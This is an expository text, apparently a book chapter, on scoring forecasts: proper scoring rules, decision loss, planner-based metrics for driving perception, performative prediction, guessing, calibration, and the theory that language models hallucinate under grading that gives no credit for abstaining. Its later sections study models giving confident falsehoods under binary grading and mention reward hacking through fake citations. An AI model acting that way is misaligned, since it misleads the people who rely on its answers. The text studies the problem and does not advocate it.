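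Imagine a user for every threshold $c$ between 0 and 1. To put all of them on one scale, let a false alarm cost the user $c$ and a miss cost $1-c$. If the outcome is $y$, a forecast of $p$ then costs that user

$$L_c(p, y) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } p > c \text{ and } y = 0 \\ 1-c & \text{if } p \le c \text{ and } y = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score adds up these costs over all users, with a weight $w(c)$ for each threshold:

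$$S(p, y) = \int_0^1 w(c)\, L_c(p, y)\, dc$$

The Brier score has a weight of 2 at every threshold, and log loss has a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$. Suppose the forecast is 0.1 and the mushroom turns out to be poisonous. Every user with a threshold of 0.1 or more kept it, so the total with a weight of 2 is

$$\int_{0.1}^{1} 2(1-c)\, dc = (1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$$

which is the Brier score. With the other weight, the factor $1-c$ cancels, and the integral of $1/c$ from 0.1 to 1 is 2.3, the log loss for the same forecast. The zero-one loss also fits this pattern, with all the weight on the user whose threshold is 0.5.

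Schervish proved a general version of this result in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), building on Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971). Under mild conditions, his version covers every score for a yes-or-no event that a forecaster can't expect to improve by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Honest forecasts do best on these scores because the true probability leads each user to the best decision for that user's costs, which minimises every term in the sum.

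When no forecast is perfect, the one with the better total score can still be worse for a particular user. Suppose half the mushrooms have a 0.5% chance of being poisonous and the other half a 40% chance. One forecaster is badly wrong about the riskier half and another is slightly wrong about the safer half, but each is exactly right about the rest.

| | True chance | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
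|---|---|---|---|
| Safer half | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Riskier half | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Brier score above the minimum | | 0.0200 | 0.0001 |
| Log loss above the minimum | | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| Forager's average cost above the minimum | | 0 | 0.25 |

Both scores favor the second forecaster, but the forager should follow the first. The first forecaster's errors mislead only users with thresholds between 40% and 60%, while the second's mislead only users with thresholds between 0.5% and 2%, including the forager. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 (about 101 at 1%, but 4 at 50%), so it shrinks the second forecaster's advantage from a factor of about 180 to about 10.

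### Scoring the decision instead of the forecast

If the developer knows which decision the forecast will feed, it is possible to score that decision directly. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize*, define a loss for problems such as finding the fastest route, where a model predicts the cost of each option and a program picks the cheapest. Let $t$ be the list of true costs and $\hat t$ the forecast. If $w^*(\hat t)$ is the decision that would be best if the forecast were true, the decision loss is

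$$\ell(\hat t, t) = t^\top w^*(\hat t) - \min_w t^\top w$$

The first term is the true cost of the decision the forecast leads to, and the second is the true cost of the best decision. For a choice between routes, the loss is how many more minutes the chosen route takes than the fastest one.

Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes and the back road takes 32.

| | Main road | Back road | Total squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
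|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 30 | 32 | | | |
| Close forecast | 33 | 31 | 10 | Back road | 2 |
| Rough forecast | 20 | 25 | 149 | Main road | 0 |

The close forecast is off by at most 3 minutes but ranks the routes in the wrong order, while the rough forecast is off by 7 and 10 minutes but ranks them correctly. Multiplying all the predicted times by ten would not change the decision loss.

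Elmachtoub and Grigas show the same effect in an experiment with 20 data points. They predicted the costs of two routes from a single measurement, using a straight line for each route, though the true relationships were curved. The lines with the lowest squared error ran close to the data but crossed in the wrong place, so the program chose the wrong route over a wide range of measurements. The lines with the lowest decision loss were far from the data, but they crossed in the right place and led to the best route for all 20 points.

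Classification is a special case. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that if the decision is which of two labels to output, and a wrong label adds a loss of 1, then the decision loss is the zero-one loss. Like accuracy, the decision loss doesn't show which way to adjust the weights, so they train on a smoother loss that is never lower than the decision loss. In their simulated routing problems, a linear model trained this way beat random forests, a much more flexible kind of model, even when the true relationship was far from linear.

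Forecasts trained for one decision may be useless for any other. Someone catching a train needs to know whether the main road takes 20 minutes or 30, and the lines that crossed in the right place would not help. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest that a developer could train on a mixture of squared error and decision loss.

### Which perception errors matter to a driver

In many self-driving cars, a perception module finds the objects around the car, and a planner uses its output to choose a path. Engineers often test the perception module alone by comparing its detections with human annotations. A common measure, the nuScenes detection score, combines how reliably the module finds objects with how accurately it places and measures them. It penalizes missing a distant parked car roughly as much as missing a car braking just ahead.

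Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring detection errors by how much they change a planner's output. Their planner was a network trained on recorded traffic to predict where a car will go over roughly the next four seconds, given the objects around it. They ran it twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measured how far apart the two predictions were. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, the standard score hardly depended on which five. The planner-based score was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast.

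To check the new score against human judgement, Philion and colleagues picked 75 scenes in which the two scores differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Online workers gave 730 responses and agreed with the planner-based score in 79% of them. The workers had no special training, and their comments suggest that some misunderstood the task, but they had little reason to favor either score.

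A larger change of plan is not always a more serious error, however. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, point out that a car might make a wide, harmless detour around a traffic cone that isn't there, or swerve slightly less than it should and hit a real one. They instead measure how an error changes the planner's preference between actions. If $U(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $a^*$ is the best action given the true situation, the change in preference for $a^*$ over another action $a$ is

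$$\Delta\xi = \mathbb{E}_{\text{perceived}}\big[U(s,a^*) - U(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\big[U(s,a^*) - U(s,a)\big]$$

They call the part of the error that affects this quantity planning-critical and the rest planning-invariant. In one of their examples, a car 2 metres wide is driving down the middle of a road, and a cone stands between 2 and 3 metres to its left. Driving on carries a penalty of 10 if the cone is in the way and 0 otherwise, and braking hard carries a penalty of 5. If the perception module places the cone 2 metres too far to the right, the cone appears to be in the car's path and the car brakes unnecessarily. If it places the cone 5 metres too far to the right, the cone appears to be safely on the other side and the car drives on, as it should, so the larger error does no harm.

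Their measure also depends on what the car can still do. One of their simulated cars needs about 30 metres to stop. For this car, failing to detect a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead is worse than failing to detect one 20 metres ahead, because at 20 metres no action could help, as with the car in the ditch.

These differences can affect which model an engineer should deploy. Li and Yang trained a detector in 15 passes through the data and saved a copy after each pass. The standard score tended to improve until the end. Li and Yang's measure and Philion and colleagues' measure did not improve much after the seventh pass, and the final copy was not among the best on either. Ten human drivers then compared 258 pairs of scenes on which Li and Yang's measure disagreed with one of the other two. The drivers agreed with Li and Yang's measure over the standard score 82% of the time, and over Philion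 and colleagues' measure 61% of the time. But the results of both planner-based measures depend on which planner is used, so a detector that looks safe with one planner may not be safe with another.

### High scores and crashes

A perception module can score almost perfectly and still cause a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such cases in a driving simulator, using two planners and five traffic situations. They first hid another vehicle from the planner for just long enough to cause a collision. They then restored as many detections as possible and added small position and angle errors, keeping only changes that raised the perception score and still led to a collision.

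| Situation | Highest detection score found with a collision |
|---|---|
| Following another car | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 0.96 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 0.97 |
| Turning left | 0.98 |

In the left turn, the planner crashed after a single missed detection among 390 and an average error of 6 centimetres in the other vehicle's position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, most of the errors the search found scored higher than 99% of a real detector's results on ordinary driving scenes.

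Such crashes may be rare. Sadeghi and colleagues had first tuned the system so that 100 random samples of typical errors caused no collisions in any of the five situations. Small random changes to the errors that the search found also usually prevented the collision. But 100 samples without a crash can't rule out a crash rate of 2% or 3%, which would be disastrous on the road.

Unlike those experiments, *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) held the total amount of error fixed while changing where it fell. Its setting was much simpler, a grid of 64 squares in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation, but only six matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key. The others include the position of a wandering object. The agent plans with a world model, a program that predicts what each action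 will lead to, and Wang and colleagues added noise to its predictions.

The agent reached the goal in 97% of runs when the noise was only in the irrelevant numbers, and in 37% when it was mostly in the relevant ones, although total prediction error was nearly the same (0.151 and 0.152). Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers alone.

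Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. The planner never reads the irrelevant numbers, so errors in them can't affect its plans. Also, 48 of the 55 models were made by adding noise to a perfect model. Among the other seven, which learned from data, neither measure predicted success reliably.

One learned model had trained on random behavior, in which the agent rarely picks up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the model predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The door therefore never opened in the model's predictions, and the agent failed every time. The model's average error was still no worse than that of noisy models that succeeded in 97% of runs, because the pickup is a single moment in a run. Another learned model had the lowest error in the relevant values but succeeded in only 4% of runs, because its predictions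 drifted into situations unlike any in its training data.

Relevance also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues added a second task in which a previously irrelevant color showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise in that color fell from 97% to 82% success, while a model with slightly higher total error stayed at 97%. Ranking these two models by any single error figure would give the wrong order for at least one of the tasks.

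### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian.

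| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and staying in the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Staying in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's lane |

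The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so its predictions repeatedly left out the evidence that the woman was steadily crossing the road.

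The zero-one loss doesn't measure the damage done by switching from one wrong label to another. Every label was wrong, so a system that called her a bicycle the whole time would have had the same error rate. But that system would have kept her earlier positions, and it might well have predicted that she would reach the car's lane.

The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to steer around Herzberg. It then suppressed braking for one second. Its developers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason, and they relied on the human operator to step in when the danger was real. The operator was looking at her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

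The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. It also found that the system's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A better classifier might have prevented the crash, but so might a tracker that kept an object's history when its label changed, or an attentive operator.

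### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect the thing they predict. The travel times in the two-route example were fixed, but if a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the main road because it is two minutes faster, the road fills up and the forecast becomes false. By contrast, the label "bicycle" didn't change what Herzberg was, and the forager's decision doesn't change a mushroom's species.

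Researchers call such predictions performative. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing it. For example, saying "I promise" makes a promise.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, made the idea mathematical. Ordinary risk is an average over a fixed distribution of cases. They let the distribution depend on the model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that results from using that model, and the performative risk is

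$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big]$$

where $z$ is a case and $\ell$ is the loss. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the cases that it brings about itself:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big]$$

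Retraining a stable model on the data collected while it is in use leaves it unchanged. But a stable model need not be optimal, because the definition of stability compares it with other models only on the cases it brought about, and the other models would have brought about different ones.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A model trained on data from before anyone published forecasts gives 70%, but publishing that forecast raises the true chance to 72%. Retraining gives 72%, which raises the true chance to 72.2%. With further retraining, the forecast and the true chance meet at about 72.2%, which is the stable forecast.

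Under squared-error loss, the optimal forecast is 75%, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Forecasting too high makes heads slightly more likely and the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the expected loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it. The expected loss is 0.2000, compared with 0.2006 for the stable forecast.

### Accurate and harmful

This mechanism is harmless in the coin example but can cause harm elsewhere. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

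Suppose a bank forecasts the chance that a firm will fail within a year, and refuses to renew the firm's loan if the forecast is above 20%. For simplicity, assume that all the firms are alike, and that 10% of them fail with a loan and 95% fail without one.

| Forecast | Bank's decision | Share of firms that fail | Expected squared error | Accuracy of the most probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
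| 10% | Renews | 10% | 0.0900 | 90% |
| 95% | Refuses | 95% | 0.0475 | 95% |

Both forecasts come true, and both are stable. If the bank retrains a model that forecasts 95%, the new data will match the forecast. An auditor who compares the forecasts with what happened will find nothing wrong, even though a loan would have saved 85 of every 100 firms.

The harmful forecast is also performatively optimal. It has lower squared error and higher accuracy because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than an uncertain success. Minimizing performative risk would make the harm worse unless the loss also counted the failures.

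The bank can't detect the problem from its records, because they contain only the results of what the bank did, as with any action. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the bank would have to renew some loans despite the forecast.

Retraining can also make a model steadily worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. In one version, the model is a single number $\theta$, and using it produces an outcome of $0.75\,\theta$. The loss is $\theta^2/2$ minus $\theta$ times the outcome, so the performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is lowest when $\theta$ is as far from zero as possible. Each round of retraining lowers the loss on the latest data, but it also multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so the model approaches zero, where the performative risk is highest.

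*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learner can always find forecasts that match the outcomes on average, even across many subgroups, however the forecasts affect what happens. The forecasts may have to be partly random. Suppose an event happens exactly when the published forecast is 50% or lower. No fixed forecast is accurate, but if the forecaster switches at random between 50% and 51%, the event will happen about half the time, close to what was forecast. Economists once doubted that social events could be forecast accurately, and Perdomo traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that public forecasts can defeat themselves.

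Such forecasts may match the outcomes and still be useless. Perdomo shows that they can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk.

A forecast can also be inaccurate but helpful. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts in the United States that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose a model gives a student a 40% chance of graduating, and the help raises that chance to 80%. If 100 such students get the help, about 80 will graduate, twice as many as the model predicted. A developer who retrained the model on these results might teach it that such students are not at risk, and the next group might then get no help.

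### Is it still only a classification?

The bank's model is coded as an ordinary classifier. It takes in a firm's records and produces a probability, which someone can later compare with what happened. But the definition of a wrong label requires each input to have a true label, or at least fixed probabilities for its labels, before the model produces an output. The bank's firms have no such fixed probability, because their chance of failing is 10% or 95% depending on the forecast.

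A simple test is whether the correct answer would have been the same if the model had produced a different output. It would be for a mushroom but not for a firm, because the output affects what happens to the firm. Comparing the output with the firm's actual outcome therefore only partly tells us whether the output was wrong. We also have to compare its consequences with those of the other possible outputs, as we do when judging an action.

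Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of performative prediction can be recast as one of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns actions from rewards. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' account, each possible model is an action, deploying it produces a new distribution of cases, and the reward depends on the resulting risk. In the basic version, the new distribution doesn't depend on earlier models, so each deployment is like a one-step run.

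In this description, the action is deploying a model, and the developer or the bank takes it. The model's outputs have consequences only because the bank has a rule that turns them into refusals. If the bank ignored the forecasts, they would be only classifications. A later section covers whether a model itself can choose anything.

The bank could also predict a firm's chance of failure with a loan and its chance without one, instead of a single chance of failure. These chances are 10% and 95%, and neither depends on the forecast. Each is an ordinary prediction with a fixed standard, and whether to lend is then an ordinary decision. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that the bank that sets interest rates predict the risk of default at each rate, but they warn that this solves only part of the problem. Once customers learn which habits lower their predicted risk, they may change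 their payment patterns to look safer, and the patterns that the model learned from old records may no longer hold.

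## Guessing

When a model produces an answer with little to support it, people say that it guessed. They may mean any of four different things:

- *Answering at random.* Chance picks the answer, as when a student rolls a die to fill in an exam question.
- *Answering on weak evidence.* The student has some reason to prefer one option, but not a strong one.
- *Answering when abstention was allowed.* The student could have declined to answer, for example by writing "I don't know", and answered anyway.
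- *Being right by luck.* The answer is correct, but the way the student reached it would usually lead to a wrong one.

An answer can be a guess in one sense and not in another. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model answered when it was allowed to abstain, and the different dates suggest that its evidence was weak. If a guess means an answer that is right by luck, though, none of these answers was a guess, because all three were wrong.

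If a mushroom classifier always outputs the most probable label and gives "edible" a probability of 0.51, it will output "edible". The evidence for that answer is weak, but the choice involves no randomness.

Feeling unsure is also different from being lucky. After a 1966 paper by Colin Radford, philosophers debated the case of someone who reliably answers exam questions correctly without realising they are reliable. Such a person would say they were guessing, but their correct answers aren't luck. A tester can't tell from one correct answer whether it was lucky, so they need to ask many similar questions.

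### What makes a guess good

*Guesswork* (Horowitz, 2026) defines a guess as a forced choice between two propositions, made with the sole aim of choosing a true one. A rational person guesses whichever seems more probable. Asked to choose between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "the next seven cars outside will all be green Toyotas", most people would pick the one about Toyotas, even though they would think it almost certainly false. If two options seem equally probable, either guess is rational, even if chosen arbitrarily.

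A classifier with a fixed list of labels must assign one of them to every input. Some ImageNet photographs show none of the 1,000 categories, and for those it can only output the label it rates most probable.

Horowitz's definition of guessing also covers choosing between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "an apple is a fruit", where nobody would say "I guess". She accepts this consequence, but L. Jonathan Cohen called guessing a substitute for proper reasoning, and Gendin held that people who guess consider their evidence too weak for knowledge. If Horowitz is right, every label a classifier outputs is a guess, so calling a wrong label a guess doesn't explain the error.

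When the choice isn't forced, a guess can be more or less specific. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a race in which Ajax has a 40% chance of winning, Benji 38%, Cody 18%, Dusty 3% and Ember 1%. "Ajax" is a good guess, and so is "Ajax, Benji or Cody", but "Cody or Ember" is terrible. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) explains such patterns as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. People can weigh the two differently, but "Cody or Ember" is bad on any weighting, because it has a 19% chance of being true, while "Ajax or Benji" is just as specific and has a 78% chance. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) keeps the trade-off but formalises it differently.

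A model that is unsure can give a partial answer instead of a full answer or none. It could name the genus of a mushroom instead of the species, or say that a birthday is in autumn instead of giving the date. Scorers that accept only exact answers give no credit for partial answers.

*Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín 2022) argues that to think something is roughly to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. It can then be rational to think that Ajax will win, even though he probably won't, if he is more likely to win than anyone else. But *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) points out that the best guess then depends on how the question is worded. The best guess at "Who will win?" is Ajax, but the best guess at "Will Ajax win?" is no. Two classifiers can conflict in the same way when one picks the most probable of many species and a yes-or-no classifier built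 from the same probabilities rejects that species.

### A guessing state, or weak evidence

Does an uncertain answer come from a different process than a confident one? Psychologists have two kinds of model for this. Suppose a listener has to say whether a faint tone is present. In a simple threshold model, the listener detects the tone on a share $d$ of the trials that contain it. On all other trials the listener has no information and says "yes" at some rate $g$, which gives

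$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{tone}) = d + (1-d)g, \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no tone}) = g$$

Guessing is a separate state in this model. Signal detection theory does without one. It assumes that every trial produces some amount of evidence, which is higher on average when there is a tone, and that the listener says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion $c$. If the evidence follows a bell curve of width 1 and the tone shifts its average from 0 to $d'$, then

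$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{tone}) = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no tone}) = \Phi(-c)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$.

A single pair of response rates isn't enough to distinguish the threshold model from signal detection theory. If a listener says "yes" on 69% of trials with a tone and 31% of trials without one, the threshold model fits with $d$ at 55%, and signal detection theory fits with $d' = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. To tell the models apart, the experimenter has to change the rewards so that the listener says "yes" more or less freely.

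| "Yes" without a tone | "Yes" with a tone, threshold model | "Yes" with a tone, signal detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 39% |
| 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 50% | 78% | 84% |

Experiments on perception usually find the curved pattern in the last column, although psychologists still defend more elaborate threshold models for some memory tasks.

A two-class softmax classifier fits signal detection theory well. The difference between its two scores is the evidence, and whoever deploys it sets the criterion for choosing between the classes. The network does the same arithmetic whether the difference is 0.1 or 5, so calling its output a guess when the difference is small only means that the evidence was weak. A large network could learn something like a separate state of not knowing, but researchers would have to find it inside the network, because uncertain answers alone don't show that it exists.

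### Correcting a score for guessing

Exam designers have long used the threshold model to estimate how much a student knows. If a test has $k$ options per question, $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones, the correction for guessing is

$$\text{number known} = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

The formula assumes that a student either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. Suppose a student gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right and 30 wrong. A random pick is wrong three times in four on average, so the student probably guessed on about 40 questions and got about 10 of those right, which leaves about 60 answers that the student knew.

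If the student can rule out two options on each of those 40 questions, about 20 guesses will be right, and the formula gives 73 instead of 60. If a common misconception leads the student to choose a wrong option every time, the formula gives 47. Language models learn from text that contains both partial clues and popular errors, so their wrong answers are rarely random in the way the formula requires.

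### Calibration

If a model states how probable its answers are, a tester can check those probabilities without deciding which answers were guesses. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated probability} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

In 1982, the statistician A. P. Dawid explained the calibration requirement using weather forecasts. It rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

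Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If one mushroom in ten is poisonous, a model that gives every mushroom a 10% chance of being poisonous is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell a poisonous mushroom from a safe one. Calibration also doesn't stop a model from producing falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could give only wrong answers, state 0% confidence in each, and have no calibration error.

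### Generated errors and misclassification

"Hallucination" is the common term for a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin as errors in binary classification. Their proof concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text.

All plausible strings of text fall into two sets, the valid ones, $V$, and the errors, $E$. A base model gives each string $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ and, for the sake of argument, contains no errors.

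Now consider a classification problem that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples come from the training distribution, and the right label for them is "valid". The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Anyone who can read off the model's probabilities can turn it into a classifier for this problem:

$$\hat f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{valid} & \text{if } \hat p(x) > 1/|E| \\ \text{error} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

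If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is this classifier's misclassification rate, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model generates strings above the threshold with how often the training text contains them. Training with cross-entropy tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down would lower the loss.

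The proof looks separately at the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

1. Some errors lie above the threshold, so the classifier accepts them. Each makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the classification problem, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$. These strings therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the misclassification rate.
2. Some valid strings lie at or below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them. Twice their share of the classification problem equals the share of the training text that lies there.
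3. The model generates strings at or below the threshold about as often as the training text contains them, give or take $\delta$. Valid strings can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because there are $|V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors.

Adding the two parts gives the bound. A version for prompts replaces $|V|/|E|$ with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

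Suppose a model must state the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data, and it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below that, so the classifier rejects them all. The only date it misclassifies is the true one, but that date makes up half the classification problem, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No string lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

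A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because such a model is badly miscalibrated, with $\delta$ equal to 1 if the training text always gives a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable for every language model. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

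### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, there is a way to estimate the error rate. Call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and let sr be the number of singletons divided by the number $N$ of training examples. If each correct answer is random and independent of the others, then with a probability of at least 99%, any training method gives

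$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of the examples are singletons, a base model should get about 20% of birthday facts wrong. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18%, less any miscalibration. With 10,000 examples they add up to about 90%, so the formula guarantees nothing.

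The model may get the singletons themselves right, since it may have memorised them. The idea of counting them goes back to Alan Turing, who used items seen once to estimate how many had not been seen at all. If many birthdays appear only once in the data, many others probably don't appear, and the model has no basis for answering questions about those. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the estimate is nearly tight, because a calibrated method that memorises every answer in its data has an error rate barely above the minimum.

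Errors can come from a model's design as well as from missing facts. Older language models predicted each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model can't favor "her mind" after the first and "his mind" after the second. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only endings, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

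### A classifier on paper

The bound holds for any base model, regardless of its internals, so it can't show that the model itself classifies anything. Analysts build the Is-It-Valid classifier by comparing the model's probabilities with a threshold that the model never uses. Similarly, a doctor can use a thermometer to classify patients as feverish or not, although the thermometer only measures temperature.

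In the birthday example, the model outputs one of the 365 dates even though the constructed classifier rejects them all. If the model had used that classifier to check its answer first, it would have rejected every date. The mismatch is like the one in the horse race, where Ajax is the best answer to "Who will win?" and "no" is the best answer to "Will Ajax win?"

The theorem relates the difficulty of generating valid answers to the difficulty of telling them from wrong ones. When wrong answers far outnumber valid ones, a generator that was well calibrated and rarely wrong could also serve as a good classifier. So where no good classifier is possible, a calibrated generator must make errors. The theorem does not show that a failed classification inside the model causes each falsehood, which is one way to read the claim that falsehoods "originate simply as errors in binary classification."

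Engineers can add a real check. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tests a composite system designed to make language models abstain when they lack evidence. With three older OpenAI models and 50 questions, the system hallucinated on 0% to 4% of questions. But two of the models had already reached 0% with only an instruction to abstain. The instruction also made those two models decline 10% of the questions they could have answered, and the composite system kept this drawback.

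### Why right-or-wrong grading favors an answer

Companies train base models further to make them useful and less prone to falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that survive to how the field grades models. They call a grader binary if it gives 1 point or 0 and always gives 0 to an abstention. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer:

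1. Every answer key that the test-taker considers possible gives 1 point to at least one response that isn't an abstention.
2. The number of possible responses is finite, so at least one of them has a chance above zero of earning the point.
3. That response has an expected score above 0, and an abstention has a score of exactly 0.

Guessing any date for the unknown birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while answering "I don't know" scores zero. The paper examines ten influential benchmarks, and nine of them, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may get only 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

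The proof concerns a test-taker who wants the highest expected score, and it doesn't show that training turns a model into one. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes how that could happen when a benchmark is also used for training. GRPO, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, any response without the right number earns 0, so abstaining can never score above the average of the attempts, and it becomes less likely whenever another attempt succeeds.

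*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that incentives explain guessing. It argues that a language model must always generate a continuation, so "guessing" is all it can do. A model does have to produce text, but that text can be "I don't know". Models vary greatly in how often they produce that answer, so the architecture can't be what prevents it. The objection is stronger against the word "guessing", if the word implies that the model considered abstaining and decided against it.

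*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) compares the account from statistics and scoring with two others. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable true answer on every input. This appears to contradict Kalai and colleagues because the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure to match the true answer, while they count only false statements as errors. The other account attributes hallucination to human raters' tendency to prefer responses that agree with them.

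A falsehood could come from missing knowledge as much as from bad incentives, and the theory doesn't separate the two. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes separating them with an experiment that compares requests whose real answer is very obscure with requests that have no answer. A model should be about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply is different in each, so the comparison shows more clearly what incentives contribute.

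### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence target $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being correct is $q$, answering is better than abstaining when

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q(1-t) > (1-q)t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > t$$

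So the best policy is to answer only if confidence exceeds $t$. This is the forager's threshold in another form. When $t$ is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so answering with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average.

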